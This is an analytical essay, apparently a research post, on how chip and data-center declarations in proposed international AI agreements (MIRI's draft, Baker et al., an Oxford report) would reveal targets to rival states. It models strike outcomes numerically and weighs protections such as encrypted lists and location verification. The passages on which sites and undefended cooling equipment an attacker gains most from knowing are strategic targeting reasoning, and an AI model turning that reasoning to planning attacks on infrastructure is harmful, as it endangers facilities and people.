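For a searcher, the most important difference between a mobile launcher and a data center is that the launcher moves. An attacker following a launcher may need a new sighting every few minutes, but Epoch reconstructed three years of work at the Horinger data center with seven high-resolution images and other public sources. False alarms are also less of a problem with data centers, because a building stays in place and an analyst who is unsure about it can order another picture next month.

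A data center also has to stay hidden for much longer than a launcher that has left its garage, which has to avoid discovery only until it fires. A state that wants a permanent deterrent, however, has to keep finding new hiding places for its launchers. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret data center. If the site takes 20 months to build, as the first AI building at Horinger did, and then needs three months to train a model, it has about a 31% chance (0.95²³) of finishing undiscovered.

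Dispersal also protects missiles better than data centers. A state with 20 launchers can retaliate if only one survives, since a single missile may destroy a city. If only one of 20 equal data centers survives, the owner keeps 5% of its compute, which is enough to run some of its models but probably not enough to continue a large training run on schedule.

Small data centers are closer to mobile missiles, because a satellite may not be able to tell them from the buildings around them. But an owner can't drive a data center to a new hiding place after an inspector or a spy has seen it. The owner would have to move the chips to another building with enough power and cooling while the rival watched the old one.

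## What proposed AI declarations would tell an attacker

An owner might also have to report moving its chips to another building. A draft international agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 would require states to give 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips and to get an international body's approval. Other researchers have proposed declarations that would reveal less, or would send the information to a jointly guarded computer instead of a rival government. No such agreement is in force, so the proposals are the best guide to what an attacker could learn.

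### What states would have to declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, is the most detailed proposal. It would require each state to gather its AI chips into declared facilities. The rule would cover every cluster with more compute than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register giving the location of every cluster, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Operators could also have to declare what the chips were doing, and inspections, cameras and sensors would be used to check.

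A new technical body would receive all this and pass it on, unfiltered, to the United States and China. China would therefore inform its main rival and receive the same information about the United States in return. A country such as the UAE would inform both powers without the same right to see their registers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier catalogue of possible methods, describes a simpler registry. States would report where their AI data centers are, how many chips each one holds and who owns them. Inspectors would look for a random sample of the chips, and cameras could show whether anyone removed any. A jointly trusted data center could rerun part of the work to confirm what the chips had been used for, but this would require access to the code. Scher and Thiergart note that governments might someday guard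 this code as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declarations of ownership from declarations of use. Organizations with thousands of AI chips would declare their clusters. They would also declare the models, data and code they used, but through hardware designed to reveal only whether they had followed the rules. The paper describes six largely independent ways to check these declarations: security features in the chips, devices that tap network traffic, sensors that measure power and heat, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

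*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), concentrates on how data centers are used. It proposes that hardware in each data center produce a cryptographic fingerprint of the center's work, similar to those in the escrow scheme for nuclear sites. The owner would later feed the code and data into a neutral data center that both sides had built and guarded together, and the other side would learn only whether the work was allowed. States could negotiate the delay between the work and this check. Both sides would still have to inspect the hardware in every data center involved, so the scheme would not hide the data centers' locations.

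### How the proposals treat the risk of attack

MIRI's draft treats exposure as an advantage. According to its notes, chips in fewer places are "easier to surveil and strike in a crisis of confidence". A state that expects to lose its chips has less reason to break the agreement. As a last resort, the draft also permits cyberattacks and military strikes against a state developing superintelligence in violation of the rules, so the register used for inspections would also identify targets.

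In a footnote, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rival could use declarations of ownership to choose military targets, but say the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. They add that deterrence and physical shielding could reduce the danger.

The precedent is weaker for a trailing power, because the two superpowers had large forces of similar size, and their submarines and mobile launchers could leave the declared bases. A state with ten data centers has no comparable reserve. Deterrence may protect the data centers of a nuclear power such as China, but it offers less protection to a state without nuclear weapons. Shielding a data center would still leave its cooling equipment exposed.

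Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Harack (2026) later adds in *AI Verification* that states fear rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. The Oxford scheme addresses this fear mainly by keeping data secret, which protects against theft more than against bombs.

### What each item adds to a rival's knowledge

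How much a declaration adds to exposure depends on what the rival could find out without it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite images, energy measurements and customs records among the possible sources.

| Declared item | What a rival may already know | What the declaration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip stock | Estimates from sales and trade | Whether the rival has found all the sites |
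| List of sites | Most large sites | Small or hidden sites |
| Chips per site | Rough figures from cooling equipment | Which buildings are full and which are nearly empty |
| Power and cooling layout | Equipment visible from above | Which parts have no backup, and where the controls are |
| Current workload | Whether the site is busy | Which site to attack, and when |

The United States would learn more from China's declared chip total than China would learn from the American one. Most American AI companies buy their chips openly, whereas Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the United States believed China's declaration, it would have a single number instead of that range.

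The register in MIRI's draft does not include the layout of power and cooling equipment, but inspectors would see it while counting chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a rival might build hidden functions for spying or sabotage into the monitoring devices. They suggest that both sides agree on a simple, public design, scan the finished devices for additions, and limit or cut their outside connections so that nobody can send a command to many of them at once.

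### Ten sites, eight of them known

Suppose a trailing power has 400,000 H100-equivalents at ten sites, and its rival has found eight of them. The rival has a 90% chance of destroying any site it attacks. In the first version, every site holds 40,000. In the second, the two sites the rival hasn't found hold 10,000 each, because hidden sites would probably be small. Of the eight it has found, two hold 100,000 each and six hold 30,000 each.

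| Result of attacking every site the rival knows | Ten equal sites | Two small hidden sites |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of compute destroyed, without the list | 72% | 85.5% |
| Average share destroyed, with the list | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of destroying at least 90% of the compute, without the list | 0% | 43% |
| Chance of destroying at least 90%, with the list | 74% | 71% |

In the second version, the site list raises the average damage by only 4.5 percentage points, but it raises the chance of near-total destruction from 43% to 71%. The small rise in average damage supports the view that a list adds little, and MIRI's researchers expect intelligence agencies to know already where the large data centers are. But an attacker who wants to stop an AI program cares about what is left afterward. Although the two small sites hold only 5% of the compute, knowing where they are means the attacker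 can miss one of the 30,000-chip sites and usually still destroy 90% of the compute, instead of having to destroy all eight known sites.

Declaring a complete list also removes an attacker's doubt about whether it has found every site. That doubt can discourage an attack even on a state that has no hidden sites.

Declaring a stock total has a similar effect, though it gives no addresses. Suppose the rival's estimate for the eight known sites could be wrong by up to 15%. If all ten sites are equal, the known ones hold 320,000 H100-equivalents and the error is at most 48,000. A declared total of 400,000 leaves 80,000 unexplained, so the rival knows that it has missed something. If the two hidden sites hold only 20,000 between them, the known ones hold 380,000 and the error could be 57,000, so the rival would not notice the missing 20,000.

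Two declarations that look harmless separately can together reveal a hidden reserve of chips. If a state declares both its total number of chips and the number at each known site, a rival can subtract the sum of the site numbers from the total. The rival still has to find the reserve, and may decide not to attack until it has. A state with no reserve is worse off in this respect, because the rival would learn from the same subtraction that there were no more chips to find.

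The state could avoid these effects by declaring only the eight sites its rival has already found. This would add almost nothing to their exposure but do little to reassure the rival, which would most want an agreement to cover the two undeclared sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines monitoring devices attached to AI chips, points out that checks at selected data centers cannot show what happens at others. Governments might then continue the AI race in secret.

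For an attacker with only a few drones or saboteurs, knowing a site's layout can help more than knowing another site's address. Suppose that in the version with equal sites, the attacker has a 50% chance of disabling a site if it aims at the building, but a 90% chance if it knows which transformer or pump has no backup. Without the layouts, it would disable four of the eight known sites on average. Learning the other two addresses would raise this to five, while learning the layouts of the eight known sites would raise it to 7.2.

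Knowledge of the workload matters most to an attacker who wants to do as little damage as possible. If the rival fears one particular project and can risk only one act of sabotage, it has at best a one-in-eight chance of picking the right site at random from those it knows. A declaration that named the project's site would tell the rival which one to attack, and a training schedule would show when an attack would make the owner lose the most work. The hardware that Baker and colleagues describe would reveal much less if it reported only that all ten sites had followed the rules.

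### Gathering chips into fewer places

MIRI's draft would let existing data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are if inspectors could secure and monitor them. States would have to move the chips from clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger facilities. If a state still had too many sites to monitor, the technical body could tell it to combine more of them. Scher and Thiergart also favor fewer sites, because each one needs guards, cameras and inspectors.

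This would remove the sites that are hardest for an attacker to find and increase the damage from each successful strike. The table assumes that the trailing power divides its compute equally among its sites, and that the attacker knows all of them and has a 90% chance of success against each.

| Number of sites | Share lost in one successful strike | Average loss if the attacker can strike only two sites | Chance of losing everything if it strikes every site |
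|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 35% |
| 4 | 25% | 45% | 66% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 81% |

An attack on every site causes an average loss of 90% in all three cases. Concentration mainly helps an attacker that has few weapons or wants to keep the attack small to avoid a wider war. It also makes total loss more likely, because fewer separate strikes have to succeed.

The owner can defend two sites more heavily than ten. If better air defenses and shielding cut the attacker's chance of destroying each of two sites from 90% to 60%, the chance of losing both is 36%, about the same as the chance of losing all ten with the weaker defenses. The average loss falls from 90% to 60%. This would help a state that mainly feared drones, but it would help less against a rival that could send many heavy missiles.

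A state that expected an attack could not easily spread its chips out again. The draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons, with notice as soon as practicable. START similarly let states disperse their mobile launchers in a crisis and report it afterward. But a state moving chips would need spare buildings with power and cooling ready, and a rival could watch those buildings.

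### What the leading power would lose

Suppose the leading power has 4 million H100-equivalents split equally among 100 sites, and the trailing power has found 80 of those sites. If the trailing power can attack only 20 sites, it destroys 18% of the leader's compute on average. Receiving the full list would not increase the damage, because the trailing power already knows of more sites than it can attack. The leader has enough weapons to attack all ten of the trailing power's sites but has found only eight, so a full list would let it attack the other two.

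Even if each side could attack every site it knew of, losing the same percentage of compute would leave the leader far ahead. After a 90% loss, the leader would still have 400,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the trailing power had before the war, while the trailing power would have 40,000.

If the United States is the leader, a site list would also reveal less new information, since the locations of many American data centers are already public. Disclosing workloads would be riskier for the United States, because it would show China which site to sabotage, and any code or training methods that reached China could help it catch up. A fair exchange might therefore have to let the trailing power keep some locations vague and the leader keep its methods secret.

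### Protections for the disclosing state

Several protections could reduce the danger. Researchers have worked out some for AI but borrowed others from nuclear agreements with few changes.

| Protection | How far it has come for AI | Nearest nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Totals before locations | Part of a staged plan on paper | The plan to let satellites count MX missiles without locating them |
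| Approximate chip location | Designed, but may need more secure chips | START's large deployment areas for mobile missiles |
| Encrypted lists | Suggested for lists of sites; related hardware tested on AI models and data | The escrow scheme for nuclear declarations |
| Inspectors from third states | Borrowed | IAEA inspections |
| Simultaneous disclosure | A shared deadline in MIRI's draft | Data exchanges under START |
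| Promises not to attack | Proposed by Mazarr of RAND | The India–Pakistan agreement |

Under MIRI's staged plan, the United States and China would confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of data centers used for their most consequential AI systems at an early stage, while other countries could begin by disclosing only how many large data centers they had. Once the full agreement took effect, states would bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Smaller ones would follow over two years. Starting with the largest clusters limits early exposure, because rivals are likely to know those sites already. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that a gradual schedule might give states more chances to hide chips.

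The time a chip takes to answer a message would show its approximate location. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within one millisecond, it can be at most 100 kilometers away, within an area of about 31,000 square kilometers. That could confirm that the chip was still in the right country without revealing its address. Timing its replies to several servers would narrow the area, so states would have to agree on how many servers to use.

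Disclosing only the approximate location of chips would do little to protect a large data center, because satellites could find it within the disclosed area. It could protect a cluster of 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building, but MIRI's draft would require the owner to move those chips to a larger site. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a system for verifying approximate locations was two to four years away. Each chip would have to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

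Encrypted lists would let the trailing power in the example commit to all ten sites at once and open only the entries for the eight its rival already knew about. The two hidden sites would stay secret until the trailing power opened their entries too.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the hardware they describe for protecting models and code could also protect declarations of ownership. In principle, a jointly guarded computer could hold the full list and reveal only whether a suspected site was on it. The rival could then check the sites it had found without seeing the rest of the list. The two sides would have to limit the number of questions, or the rival could search the whole country by asking about one map square after another.

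Engineers have tested part of this technology on AI. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which they inspected each other's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. The demonstration used *confidential computing*, a feature of some chips that lets an approved program process secret data and release only the result. Harack thinks current versions are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break in. The demonstration did not test whether a state could protect a list of military targets.

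Inspectors from third states would help only if they did not pass on everything they saw. Iran has complained that IAEA inspectors pass on what they learn. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible model for AI. MIRI's draft gives the technical body no power to withhold information from the United States or China. It does allow less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Both the inspected state and the state requesting a special inspection would have to approve the inspectors.

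Even a discreet inspectorate would hold a valuable collection of secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that a regulator that gathered reports on compute would learn a great deal about countries' strengths and risks. Staff who later moved to another country could take some of this knowledge with them. Harack argues for automated checks partly because engineers can design a program to delete the data it has examined, while a human inspector can't be made to forget it.

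Simultaneous disclosure prevents one side from collecting the other's list and then withholding its own. The two sides could first exchange fingerprints of their lists and then reveal the lists together, so that neither could change its list after reading the other's. Even so, a state with ten sites would give up more of its protection than a state with 100.

A state could also avoid disclosing exact locations. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments might not need to know where chips were if they could control them remotely, for example through a license that an international regulator had to renew. This would keep the chips' locations from an attacker, but whoever controlled the licenses could shut the chips down without knowing where they were. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce this danger if hackers could not forge the approvals.

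The Oxford report recommends research on another possibility, data centers in shipping containers that inspectors could check before the owner moved them to undisclosed locations. These containers would be the closest AI equivalent of a mobile missile launcher. A group of them with 1,000 H100s would need about a megawatt of power wherever it stopped, so an attacker could look for prepared sites with large enough power connections. The report presents the idea mainly as a way to reassure armed forces and similar institutions, and does not treat it as a finished design.

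Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI data centers away from advanced military equipment. Inspectors would then see fewer unrelated secrets, and an attack on that equipment would be less likely to damage the data centers.

A promise not to attack declared sites would protect those that a state could neither hide nor move. MIRI's draft does nearly the opposite by having states agree not to retaliate if another member carries out a justified and proportionate strike to stop the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would review each strike afterward in a council that decides by consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself. A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its declared clusters. Even then, other members could attack it if they had credible evidence that it was building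 superintelligence.

The draft forbids using such strikes as a pretext for wider military aims, but it could not stop a rival from using the register in an unrelated war.
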